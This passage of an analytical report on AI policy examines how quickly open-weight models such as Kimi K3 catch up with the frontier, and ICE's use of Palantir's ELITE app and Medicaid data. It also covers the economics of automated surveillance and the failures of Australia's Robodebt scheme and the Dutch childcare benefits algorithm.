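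Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis are more optimistic about open models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), they divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. It took 8.5 months for reasoning models. For agents, it took 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Opus 4.5, or six to match GPT-5.2. They conclude that the catch-up time halves in each era.

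Three eras give only two changes to judge from, and six months is still well over half of 8.5 months. Their measure can also shrink while the lag stays the same, because closed developers have usually released better models by the time an open model matches an earlier closed one. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 for daily work, although the open-weight Kimi K3 may score higher on the benchmarks they chose.

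### Kimi K3 and the supply of chips

Kimi K3 is the best evidence that a small company can get close to the frontier. Its developer, Moonshot, has roughly 300 employees, according to The Decoder. Moonshot announced the model on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. Only 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters are active, about as many as in the worked example. According to the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), changes in design, data and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning compute into capability.

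Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the release alarmed people in Washington and Silicon Valley who had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. But Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), conceded that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall and was noticeably less pleasant to use. The blogger scaling01 found that K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published. Using early results to estimate K3's score on Epoch's index, scaling01 put the lag at between 4.4 and 5.3 months, which is roughly the usual gap.

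Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, told the World Economic Forum that the company had focused on research and efficiency because it could not simply add compute, according to Fortune (2026). But it still needed many American chips, which US rules are meant to keep from Chinese companies. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Tom's Hardware) relays a report that Moonshot used two Chinese firms' stocks of Blackwell chips, which were Nvidia's newest at the time. Neither firm had enough, so Moonshot had to link servers in different data centres. A White House official, Michael Kratsios, said Moonshot had also used such chips in Thailand.

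Moonshot is small, but it also had the backing of a very large company. It had an arrangement with Alibaba, one of its investors, for 20,000 chips of the older Hopper generation, according to The Next Web. If these were as fast as H100s, they could complete the run in the worked example in 26 days. The Information's *Chinese AI Startup Moonshot Seeks More Nvidia Blackwell Chips for Next Model* reported that Moonshot wants to make its next model, K4, considerably larger and would need more of Nvidia's advanced chips to train it.

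### Z.ai and Huawei

Z.ai, which researchers from Tsinghua University founded in Beijing in 2019, had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI. It could build GLM-5.2 because investors expected its revenue to grow much larger. It was worth $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and about $65 billion by mid-July. A company can join the followers without large profits or a hyperscaler parent, as long as stock market investors are willing to fund it.

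Z.ai is also the usual example of a developer that can train models without Nvidia's chips. It says it trained an image generator on hardware from Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, and many people believe that its language model GLM-5, released in February 2026, was trained on Huawei's chips too. If so, American export controls can slow a Chinese developer but cannot stop it from building capable models. GLM-5 scored just below OpenAI's o3, released ten months earlier, on Epoch's index, though the difference is within the margin of error.

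Huawei's chips may not be good enough for frontier models yet. According to Tom's Hardware, a researcher at a large Chinese technology company considered it difficult or impossible to train frontier models on Chinese chips. The researcher said the chips are a generation or two behind Nvidia's and that buyers wait months for them. One GLM model would not refute this, because a developer might train one good model on slower chips and still be unable to run enough experiments to keep up.

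### Meta's changes of course

Meta has the compute of a frontier developer, so it can largely choose what to publish. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". But Muse Spark, the first model from the company's new Superintelligence Labs, was proprietary when it came out on 8 April 2026 (Ars Technica, *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark*, 2026).

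Meta's decision not to publish the weights of Muse Spark made a large difference to how far open models lag behind closed ones. On Epoch's index, the leading closed model, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 158, Muse Spark scored 155, and GLM-5.1, an open-weight model released the day before Muse Spark, scored 150. If Meta had published the weights, the gap would have fallen from about eight points to three.

In August Meta moved back towards open models. It released the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer, and said it would publish a version of Muse Spark in the following weeks, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. Baidu, a Chinese search company, also began releasing weights after DeepSeek's success with R1, while Epoch saw signs in April 2026 that Alibaba was becoming more closed. The lag therefore depends on a few companies' commercial plans as well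 as on technical skill.

### Public and national projects

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the country's national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a publicly funded model, in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, all of them active, and the consortium trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. This took 6.3 × 10^24 operations, about twice as many as training Kimi K2. Yet Kimi K2, released two months earlier, was much more capable.

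A public body can pay for a respectable training run and still not get a frontier model, because it lacks the years of experiments that make a run efficient. Apertus also had aims other than performance, and its makers left out data whose owners had objected to its use in AI training.

South Korea is trying to build national models with private companies. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one that is part of a government programme for "sovereign" models and has 688 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active. Another Korean model, Solar Open 2, has 15 billion active parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. By the method above, its final training run would cost a little over $1 million. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) says it roughly matches DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is more than six times its size, at Korean office work. A country that mainly wants a model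 for its own language and office work may not need a frontier model.

These newcomers borrow from others' published work. A.X K2's developers chose the number of attention heads, one of a model's basic dimensions, based partly on Moonshot's findings. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes an open-source family unrelated to Moonshot's K2, takes the dimensions of three models from Alibaba's Qwen3. Open publication therefore helps more organisations build models as well as use them.

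### How much distillation explains

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. Epoch considers three explanations for how companies that spend so much less can be only months behind.

Developers with fewer resources might have better ideas, and scarcity encourages efficiency. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* adds that Chinese laboratories can devote more of their compute to training because they have fewer customers to serve. But richer companies can also hire excellent researchers and test many more ideas.

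Developers might copy other people's ideas. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months. But copying helps everyone, since American companies read Chinese papers too.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is different because it mainly helps developers that are behind the leaders. DeepSeek, for example, openly trained smaller Alibaba models on answers from its own R1. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch estimates that about four billion tokens of R1's output are enough for this kind of distillation, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

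Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. A distilled model may do well on the targeted tests but worse on broad knowledge. Models learn to reason in many settings largely through their own trial and error, which still requires a lot of compute.

Anthropic has accused several Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission. According to The Next Web, it said that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts in the largest such campaign against it. Even if Anthropic is right about the accounts, they do not show how much distillation improved Qwen. Anthropic also has a commercial stake in the dispute.

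Kratsios made a similar accusation about K3 and Anthropic's Fable, but The Next Web noted that he gave no evidence. Fable 5 came out 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, and a large training run takes weeks or months, so Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last stages of training, but probably not to build the underlying model. It might have used earlier Claude models over a longer period. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why K3 is so much weaker at hacking than at other tasks.

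Others think this discussion underrates the labs behind the leaders. A week before K3 appeared, SemiAnalysis called Chinese laboratories "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", The Decoder reported. After the release, Anika Somaia of DeepMind cited that line and argued that export controls and the hyperscalers' spending both rest on the assumption that compute determines capability. K3 weakens that assumption. But Moonshot itself said K3 trailed the leading models, and the company is looking for more Nvidia chips, so compute still seems to limit how far good research can go.

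The answer matters for power as well as commercial fairness. If the followers' success comes mostly from distillation, they depend on the leaders' willingness to sell access to their best models, whereas the leaders can do little to stop them if it comes from efficient research.

### What it takes to run a model

Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 AI accelerator chips, many more than are needed just to hold the weights. At $2 per chip-hour, 64 chips cost about $1.1 million a year. Newer hardware reduces the number needed, and NVIDIA's *Kimi K3* page lists a test on eight GB300 chips.

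Demand for K3 exhausted Moonshot's capacity, and the company put new subscribers on a waiting list, according to Tom's Hardware. But other companies could host the model once the weights were public.

Meta's Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and would normally need about 55 gigabytes of memory. Meta compressed it to under 20, so it runs on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for such cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less. A local newspaper or small charity can therefore expect to have its own model roughly as capable as those the leading companies were selling a year earlier.

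Many companies have the money and skill to adapt a large model but not to build one. Fortune reported that Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, used a Kimi model to help build its coding agent, Composer 2. In Mozilla's survey of about 1,400 developers, 27% named the cost of infrastructure as a challenge with open models, and 23% named the difficulty of deploying them. Only 17% said the models did not perform well enough.

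### Signs that the circle is widening or narrowing

The clearest sign that more developers can build capable models would be a strong model trained entirely on Chinese chips, if its developer could do the same with its next model. Another sign would be a shorter lag behind the frontier on private benchmarks, since a shorter lag on public ones may only mean that developers have practised for them. A third would be a project outside the United States and China, such as South Korea's, coming within six months of the frontier on general tests and not only on tests in its own language.

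The leading firms' share of the world's compute is the best early warning that fewer developers will be able to build capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15 to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. In an illustration from Epoch, they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, which would give them about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. Epoch does not predict this, because chip factories and investors may not keep up. If it did happen, anyone else who wanted to train a large model would find little compute left to rent.

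Restrictions could have a similar effect. The Remote Access Security Act, a proposed American law, would treat renting advanced chips to a Chinese company over the internet as exporting them, which would close the route that Moonshot reportedly used in Thailand. Leading developers could also keep their best models for themselves or for selected customers, which would make distillation harder. The followers' progress over the next year would then show how much they had relied on it. Tang Jie of Z.ai has already said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening".

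The number of companies that build capable models could also grow while the number that release the weights shrinks. If Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek all kept their next models closed, China would have as many capable developers as before, but the rest of the world would be left with the last weights they had released.

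## Surveillance by governments and their suppliers

Governments do not need a frontier model to watch people. The best-documented recent cases are an app that US immigration officers use to find people to deport and the facial recognition systems that Chinese police buy. Both depend much more on records and cameras than on advanced AI, so any decision about model weights could have only a limited effect on them.

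### What ICE bought from Palantir

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), has used Palantir's software to manage its cases since 2014. In April 2025, ICE signed a $30 million contract to extend that software into an "Immigration Operating System" (ImmigrationOS). Feng and Stanley (2026), in *All the Ways Palantir is Assisting Trump’s Abusive Removal Campaign*, list three purposes from the contract documents: selecting and arresting people, tracking in near real time who leaves the country or overstays a visa, and managing the logistics of deportation. Feng and Stanley work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which opposes the deportation campaign. The contract runs until September 2027 and is part of a larger deal now worth more than $145 million.

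ICE did not ask other companies to bid, arguing that the work was urgent and that only Palantir could do it. Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026), in *From Records to Raids*, point out that this reasoning can be circular. If Palantir is the only practical supplier because ICE already relies on it, each purchase helps to justify the next. Open weights would do little to reduce this reliance, because ICE depends on Palantir's knowledge of the agency's databases and procedures, not on a model that only Palantir has.

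Officers also use a Palantir app called ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement). In January 2026, 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* revealed, from internal ICE material, that the app maps potential targets, opens a dossier on each person and gives a "confidence score" for the person's current address. The news site then published a version of the manual in *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*. According to Feng and Stanley, the guide lists the health department and the citizenship agency as data sources, along with CLEAR, which is probably a commercial database that Thomson Reuters sells to police.

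This is strong evidence of what ELITE can do because it comes from instructions written for its users. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues could not establish whether ICE bought ELITE as part of ImmigrationOS or separately, so the $30 million may not be ELITE's price.

In *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026), five ICE officials say the app came as standard on every deportation officer's phone by September 2026. One officer said new recruits could open it before they had passed a full background check. Loftus does not name the officials, but they work in different regions, which makes a shared local grievance less likely. Neither DHS nor Palantir responded.

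### Medicaid records

Medicaid is the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and patients give it their addresses to get treatment. In 2025 the agency that runs it agreed to share personal data on nearly 80 million patients with ICE, as Bove (2026) reported in *Palantir/ICE connections draw fire as questions raised about tool tracking Medicaid data*. A group of states sued.

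Judge Vince Chhabria blocked the sharing of Medicaid data with ICE in August 2025 but allowed part of it in December. Washington Examiner's *Federal judge rules Trump administration can share illegal immigrants’ Medicaid data with ICE* quotes his finding that sharing basic details such as addresses was "clearly authorized by law". He called the rest of the policy "totally unclear", according to The Washington Times (2025). Some of this reuse of health records is therefore legal, at least for now, and critics who call all of it unlawful go further than the court did.

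Officials then exceeded what the judge had allowed. NHPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) sets out what they admitted:

- In January 2026 the health agency gave ICE a file on refugees in Minnesota that included US citizens, and another on millions of people that included legal residents.
- In late May, after the government had admitted this, Chhabria paused the sharing.
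- In July the government disclosed that the health agency had sent the larger file to ICE again by mistake. ICE deleted it, then found a day later that half a dozen users still had the January copy.
- The states reported that ICE had also passed the improperly shared data to Palantir.

An ICE official declared that nobody had used the re-sent file for law enforcement, but that the agency could not promise it had found every copy. Palantir said its customers control their own data and that it had purged the dataset on the government's instructions. When the states asked how officials had checked, they learned that ICE had shared the data in a Microsoft Teams chat and someone had since deleted it there. This is weak proof that no copies remain, because a recipient may have saved the file elsewhere.

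It is less certain that ELITE uses Medicaid records. Bove writes that it does, but 404 Media's material names the health department, which also holds other records. The July filings show that a Medicaid file reached Palantir, but they don't show that anyone loaded it into ELITE. Medicaid records are a likely source because ICE wanted the data partly for the addresses, but nobody has published a document showing whether ELITE uses them.

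In September, Judge Chhabria ruled that ICE may not have the Medicaid data of immigrants with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. He told the two sides to work out how the limit should apply to people with temporary protection from deportation.

### Testimony in Oregon

The best evidence of how officers use ELITE comes from a lawsuit over arrests around Woodburn, an Oregon town with many agricultural workers. In December 2025 an ICE officer testified that the app was "kind of like Google Maps" and showed where people were likely to be. The officer said of the confidence score that "the app could say 100 percent, and it's wrong," according to a letter from members of Congress that Rep. Goldman's office (2026) published.

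The people on the map have what officers call an "immigration nexus". According to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*, the judge, Mustafa Kasubhai, noted that this could mean any earlier contact with the immigration authorities, including by people who had since become citizens. He also cited testimony that ELITE's leads were generally not accurate.

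On the day of the arrests, officers went to an apartment complex after receiving "intelligence" from their Portland office. They checked number plates there and followed a van because its registered owner was on a target list, without confirming who was driving. An officer photographed the woman who later became the lead plaintiff and ran the picture through Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app. One search returned a "similar person" and another returned somebody else.

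Some accounts call areas that ELITE identifies "target rich". In this testimony, an officer used the phrase because officers had learned from number plates that several vehicles at the complex belonged to people with a criminal record or an immigration nexus. It is unclear how much of the Portland office's intelligence came from ELITE. Another agent testified that his team had verbal orders to make eight arrests a day, which would give officers a reason to look for places with many possible targets instead of one particular person.

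In February 2026 Kasubhai found that ICE was likely breaking the law by arresting people without a warrant and without judging whether each person would otherwise escape. He ordered ICE to stop such arrests in Oregon and to report on its warrantless arrests every 30 days. The government appealed in April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. The order is preliminary and concerns how officers make arrests. It does not ban the ELITE app or find that the app's errors caused a particular wrongful arrest.

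This is what Bovens means by accountability, because the court ordered the officers involved in the arrest to attend in person and answer questions, and then imposed consequences on their agency. The officers already knew that the scores could be wrong, so nobody had to inspect a model's weights to find out.

### The answers from DHS and Palantir

DHS describes ELITE much more modestly than its critics do. In *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, an entry in its 2025 inventory of AI uses, DHS says that language models extract addresses from records such as warrants and rap sheets (lists of a person's arrests and convictions). It says officers check the results and base enforcement decisions on a full investigation, so the outputs are only "normalized address data", meaning addresses in a standard format, and not a principal basis for decisions about anybody.

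This may be accurate about the language model but misleading about the app. The entry assesses the AI that reads the documents, while the officer in Oregon was describing the map and the score. Even if an officer properly checks an address before making an arrest, the officer could have chosen the neighbourhood because of the map.

The description has legal consequences. Federal rules ask agencies to apply extra safeguards to manage the risks of "high-impact" AI. DHS decided that these did not apply to ELITE, which it put in a category for systems that it had presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not. FedScoop counted 46 active DHS systems in that category, compared with 51 that the department did rate as high-impact. Many of the 46 belong to ICE and the border agency. According to Loftus, DHS also never published the privacy assessment that the law requires for ELITE.

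A separate law on matching records between agencies may require DHS to notify people and let them correct their data before acting against them. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues found no sign that anyone had received such a notice, but they could not confirm that the law covers ELITE.

In April 2026, a group of Democratic members of Congress sent DHS 11 questions in a letter that Goldman's office published, and asked for answers within ten days. They asked what data ELITE processes, how many officials may use it, whether the department keeps information about citizens and peaceful protesters, and whether anybody has assessed the Palantir systems, among other questions. Whether or not DHS replied, Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues still found no public information in September about ELITE's precise data sources, accuracy, contract or safeguards.

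The letter also quotes denials by ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons. He told a House committee in February that "there is no database that's tracking United States citizens", and two days later he told senators, "we don't have a database." He probably meant a database of citizens or protesters, because the DHS entry says that ELITE draws on ICE's Enforcement Integrated Database. Even this narrower denial fits poorly with the testimony that naturalised citizens can appear on ELITE's map, although a list that includes citizens is not necessarily a programme for tracking them.

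Palantir has been more willing to discuss its principles than the details. Palantir (2026), a reply to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, described the company's "abiding concern" for how and where customers use its products, and for how close that use comes to human rights violations. EFF answered that the company had not addressed evidence of racial profiling, such as the finding that nearly one in five ICE arrests were street arrests of Latin American people with no criminal history or removal order. That figure supports a serious criticism of ICE, but it does not show how many of those arrests began with a Palantir lead.

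### Facial recognition and protest in China

Most evidence about ELITE concerns individual operations, so it cannot show how surveillance affects a whole society. The best attempt to measure that effect is *AI-tocracy* (2023), a study of facial recognition in China by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. It combines records of 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of news reports, with records of nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019.

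They tested three links:

1. **From unrest to purchases.** Local governments bought more facial recognition and more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area.
2. **From purchases to later unrest.** A simple comparison would mislead, because the authorities buy most where they expect trouble. The economists therefore used the weather, since people protest more in some conditions than in others. Weather that usually brought people out had less effect in places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition.
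3. **From purchases to new products.** Companies that won these contracts produced about 49% more software in the following two years, including products for commercial customers.

The first link is the strongest, because the purchases closely followed the unrest. The second is weaker because, although the weather is random, the purchases are not, and a city that buys cameras may also hire more police or arrest more organisers. The economists allowed for differences such as local wealth, but acknowledged that they could not directly estimate the technology's effect on unrest. News reports may also miss more protests in places with tighter control, which would make surveillance look more effective than it is.

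If the third link holds, government spending on repression funds better technology, which the companies can then sell elsewhere. They gain from the government's fear of protest even if they don't share its aims.

Evidence about language models in Chinese policing and censorship is more recent and more limited. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked dataset of 133,000 examples for a system that uses a language model to flag sensitive material, including complaints about rural poverty and corrupt police. The leak shows that somebody was building such a system, but not who ran it or how well it worked. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts whose users sought help with surveillance proposals, including one for a tool to compare the travel bookings of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, with police records. That proposal is evidence of intent, but the police may never have bought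 the tool.

### Why watching people gets cheaper

Governments have always had to choose whom to watch, because each additional person took up officers' time. Technology was making surveillance cheaper long before language models. In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014), Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani estimated that following a suspect covertly by car cost American police $275 an hour, while a GPS tracker left on the suspect's car for 28 days cost 36 cents an hour.

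Language models do something similar for reading. Suppose an agency has the messages of a million people, and each person's come to 10,000 words a week:

- A human reader who manages 250 words a minute needs 40 minutes a week for each person, or about 35 hours a year. At $20 an hour that costs roughly $700 a person, or $700 million in total, and the agency would need about 17,000 full-time readers.
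- A model would process about 13,300 tokens a week for each person, or 690,000 a year. At 30 cents per million tokens, about twice the average price on OpenRouter in late November 2026, that costs 21 cents a person, or $210,000 in total.

The agency would still have to obtain the messages and act on what it found, so the whole operation would not become thousands of times cheaper. But a shortage of staff to read messages once protected most people, and that protection has largely gone.

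Automated reading on this scale also produces many false suspicions. Suppose 100 of the million people are planning a violent crime, and the model correctly flags 90 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The agency's list then contains 90 guilty people and about 10,000 innocent ones. A careful agency would use the list only as a starting point, but one with an arrest quota might rely on it more heavily.

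AI also makes records collected for one purpose easier to use for another. Before an officer could see an address from a scanned warrant on a map, somebody had to read the document and type the address in a standard format. DHS says language models now do this for ELITE. Legal limits on the purposes for which an agency may use records therefore matter more than they used to, because the effort of combining records no longer restrains the agency.

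Defenders of such systems can reply that better data makes enforcement more precise. An accurate address could spare a family a raid meant for a previous tenant, and combining records can help police find a violent fugitive. Whether ELITE makes enforcement more precise depends on its error rate, which DHS has not published.

### How much of this needs a frontier model

ELITE uses language models to extract addresses, which a small model can do well. DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* describes another Palantir system, which uses a language model to briefly summarize each tip from the public and suggest a category from a fixed list. The model can also translate the summary into English. This is also routine work for a model well behind the frontier. DHS says only that both systems use commercially available models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the weights are open.

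Facial recognition is a different technology from large language models, and the Chinese purchases in *AI-tocracy* were made before OpenAI released GPT-3. A specialised model turns each face into a set of numbers and looks for the closest match in a database, so its power comes largely from the photographs. *Mission Creep* (Hubbard, 2026) puts the number of images behind Mobile Fortify at more than 200 million. Tech Policy Press counted at least 23 DHS systems that use facial recognition or something similar, though some only check whether an uploaded photo is suitable for an identity card.

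Withholding the weights of frontier models would therefore have stopped almost none of the surveillance described here, and publishing them would not have given the people on ELITE's map a way to correct an address. Whether weights are published matters more for surveillance that needs judgement, such as following a conversation full of slang and irony in several languages, or using thousands of AI agents to investigate people individually. Better models would make fewer mistakes at this work. A supplier's refusal, like Anthropic's refusal to permit mass surveillance of Americans, could therefore deprive an agency of something it cannot easily replace, but only until an adequate model is available without conditions.

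### What would show growth and harm

Spending and counts of AI systems are poor measures of growth in surveillance. A contract's value does not show how many people officers look up, and an inventory counts a photo checker and a national map of targets as one system each. The categories also change, so Nextgov had to sort the 2024 entries itself to compare them with the 2025 ones in *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). It would be more useful if ICE reported every year, in the same way, how many officers used ELITE, how many people they searched for, how many of those were citizens, and which new sources of data it had added.

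To measure harm, researchers would need to link the app's use to outcomes. The Deportation Data Project has obtained ICE's enforcement records up to 10 March 2026 through litigation. If ICE also disclosed which arrests began with an ELITE lead, researchers could compare how often those arrests and others involved a wrong address, a citizen or a legal resident. If some offices got the app before others, researchers could check whether mistaken arrests rose or fell once an office had it.

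The Medicaid lawsuit offers another way to test whether data sharing deters people from seeking care. From August 2025 until early January 2026, the judge's order protected patients' data only in the states that had sued. If sharing deters people, enrolment among eligible immigrants should have fallen more in the other states. The comparison would be imperfect, because the states that sued have Democratic attorneys general and also differ from the rest in how far local police cooperate with ICE. Patients may also not have known which states the order covered, and those who feared the policy regardless of where they lived would have stayed away in both groups of states.

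## Automated decisions that people cannot contest

Governments and companies also use software to help decide what people owe, what care they receive and who gets a job interview. The best-documented failure is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare payments. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents about the scheme. The commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains how Robodebt worked and why it lasted so long.

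### How Robodebt created debts

Australian law bases a person's benefit on what they earn in each fortnight, so that somebody who loses a job gets help while they need it. The tax office had only a total from each employer, often for the whole financial year. The Department of Human Services compared this total with what the person had declared and asked them to explain any difference. If they did not reply, or confirmed the total, the software spread it evenly across the fortnights in the period and recalculated the benefit.

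Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100.

1. In each of the first 13 fortnights she earns $2,000 and claims nothing.
2. In each of the other 13 she earns nothing and receives $500. This comes to $6,500, and she is entitled to all of it.
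3. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year. The software divides this by 26 and treats her as earning $1,000 every fortnight.
4. Somebody earning $1,000 would lose $450 of the benefit and keep $50, or $650 over 13 fortnights.
5. The software concludes that the government overpaid her by $5,850. A 10% penalty brings the debt to $6,435.

Income averaging can produce a mistaken debt for someone who has declared everything correctly. It gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but Peter Whiteford analysed government data and found that almost nobody with income had completely stable earnings, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

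The department had used tax data before, but only to choose which cases its staff should investigate. They reviewed about 20,000 cases a year, checking the file, contacting the person and, if necessary, asking the employer for details. After September 2016, Robodebt sent 20,000 notices a week. People had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Staff left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

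In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact. Some of the others had moved house and never saw the letter. By late January 2017, 76% of the people in the online system, or 99,404, had debts based on averaging.

### Why it took four years to stop

In late 2014, government lawyers warned that averaging might be unlawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the new approach would not change how officials assessed income.

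In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme's business rules. Officials first gave him only a new legal opinion in favour of averaging. When he pressed them, they gave him the 2014 advice with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. He reported that the rules accurately captured the legal requirements, and ministers then used his report as proof that the scheme was legal.

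Several members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where people could challenge their debts, ruled that averaging alone could not prove that anybody owed money. The department corrected those individual cases, did not appeal, and kept averaging other people's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, which made them easier to ignore. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that averaging was unlawful, but officials neither had the draft completed nor acted on it.

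When one recipient sued in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case. In September the Solicitor-General, one of the government's senior lawyers, advised that averaging alone could not establish a debt. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from the tax office's figures. Shortly afterwards it formally settled a second lawsuit, and the court declared that averaged income could not establish a debt.

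The Australian government claimed at least $1.763 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). It collected about $751 million of this from 381,000 of them, and agreed in 2020 to refund it. A settlement in 2021 added $112 million. In June 2026 the court approved a second settlement of up to $548.5 million, after the Royal Commission uncovered evidence that the victims' lawyers had not seen. About 125,000 registered claimants will share $475 million of it, according to Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*.

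Most claimants can choose a fixed payment of $1,750 or $1,000, or ask for an individual assessment. The court expects the last payments in July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death.

Individual officials faced fewer consequences. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate, partly because it could not impose sanctions (Curtis, *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*). It later investigated, and its *Operation Myrtleford* report found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues during work on the Cabinet proposal and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four. It referred neither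 official for prosecution because their key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was too weak.

The Royal Commission described Robodebt's automation as a system of rigid business rules, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Publishing the model would not have helped, because there was no hidden model. The fault was in the arithmetic and the law, and both were open to challenge early on. Australia's main association of welfare charities explained the problem with averaging to the minister in December 2016, and the Ombudsman had seen and approved the rules.

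The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. This could expose errors that are harder to see than Robodebt's faulty income averaging. For Robodebt itself, the commission's recommendation to publish tribunal decisions that matter for social security policy would probably have helped more. Other recipients and their lawyers could then have used the early rulings, and the department would have found it harder to treat each one as an isolated case.

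### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities began using a model that scored applications for childcare benefits by how likely they were to contain errors. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model used Dutch citizenship as an input and gave applicants without it higher risk scores. The model also changed its own scoring as it learned from past cases.

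After a high score, the authorities suspended the family's payments and an official investigated, but the official could not see what had produced the score. Parents who asked which information was wrong or which document was missing often got no answer.

The penalties were severe even for honest mistakes. A missing signature could lead the authorities to demand back everything a family had received. Low-income families could receive up to 96% of their childcare costs, so they had the most to repay, often tens of thousands of euros. If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt was above €3,000, they automatically assumed intent or gross negligence and refused to let the parent pay in instalments. The authorities also had to recover enough money to pay for their fraud detection, which gave them a reason to pursue doubtful cases.

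The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed all the applications from 2014 and 2018. It found that the authorities were up to twice as likely to select parents of foreign descent for checks, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022). Many people of foreign descent are Dutch citizens, so removing the citizenship question might not have closed this gap.

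The scandal brought down the Dutch government in January 2021. By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation and the government had recognised 43,753 as victims, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). On average they received about €40,400. A quick first check had missed about 14,740 of the recognised victims, or about a third, whom caseworkers identified after a fuller review that included hearing the parent's own account. This suggests that case files can leave out a lot of relevant information.

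Total compensation is more than €1.7 billion, according to government answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house of parliament. About 60% of the victims received the minimum of €30,000. The government acknowledges in a letter (Officiële Bekendmakingen, 2026) that press reports of possible overcompensation have raised questions in parliament. In 2021, however, Amnesty International complained that the scheme offered no redress for discrimination. Both criticisms could be right, because a flat minimum can exceed some families' losses without addressing why the authorities singled them out.

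Publishing the model would have helped more here than in Australia. A list of its inputs would have been enough for people to see that it used citizenship and object at once, but with the model, researchers could also have measured how much citizenship raised a family's score. Neither disclosure would have changed the rules that turned a missing signature into a debt of thousands of euros, and Amnesty International does not claim that the model caused all the harm.

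### The SyRI judgment

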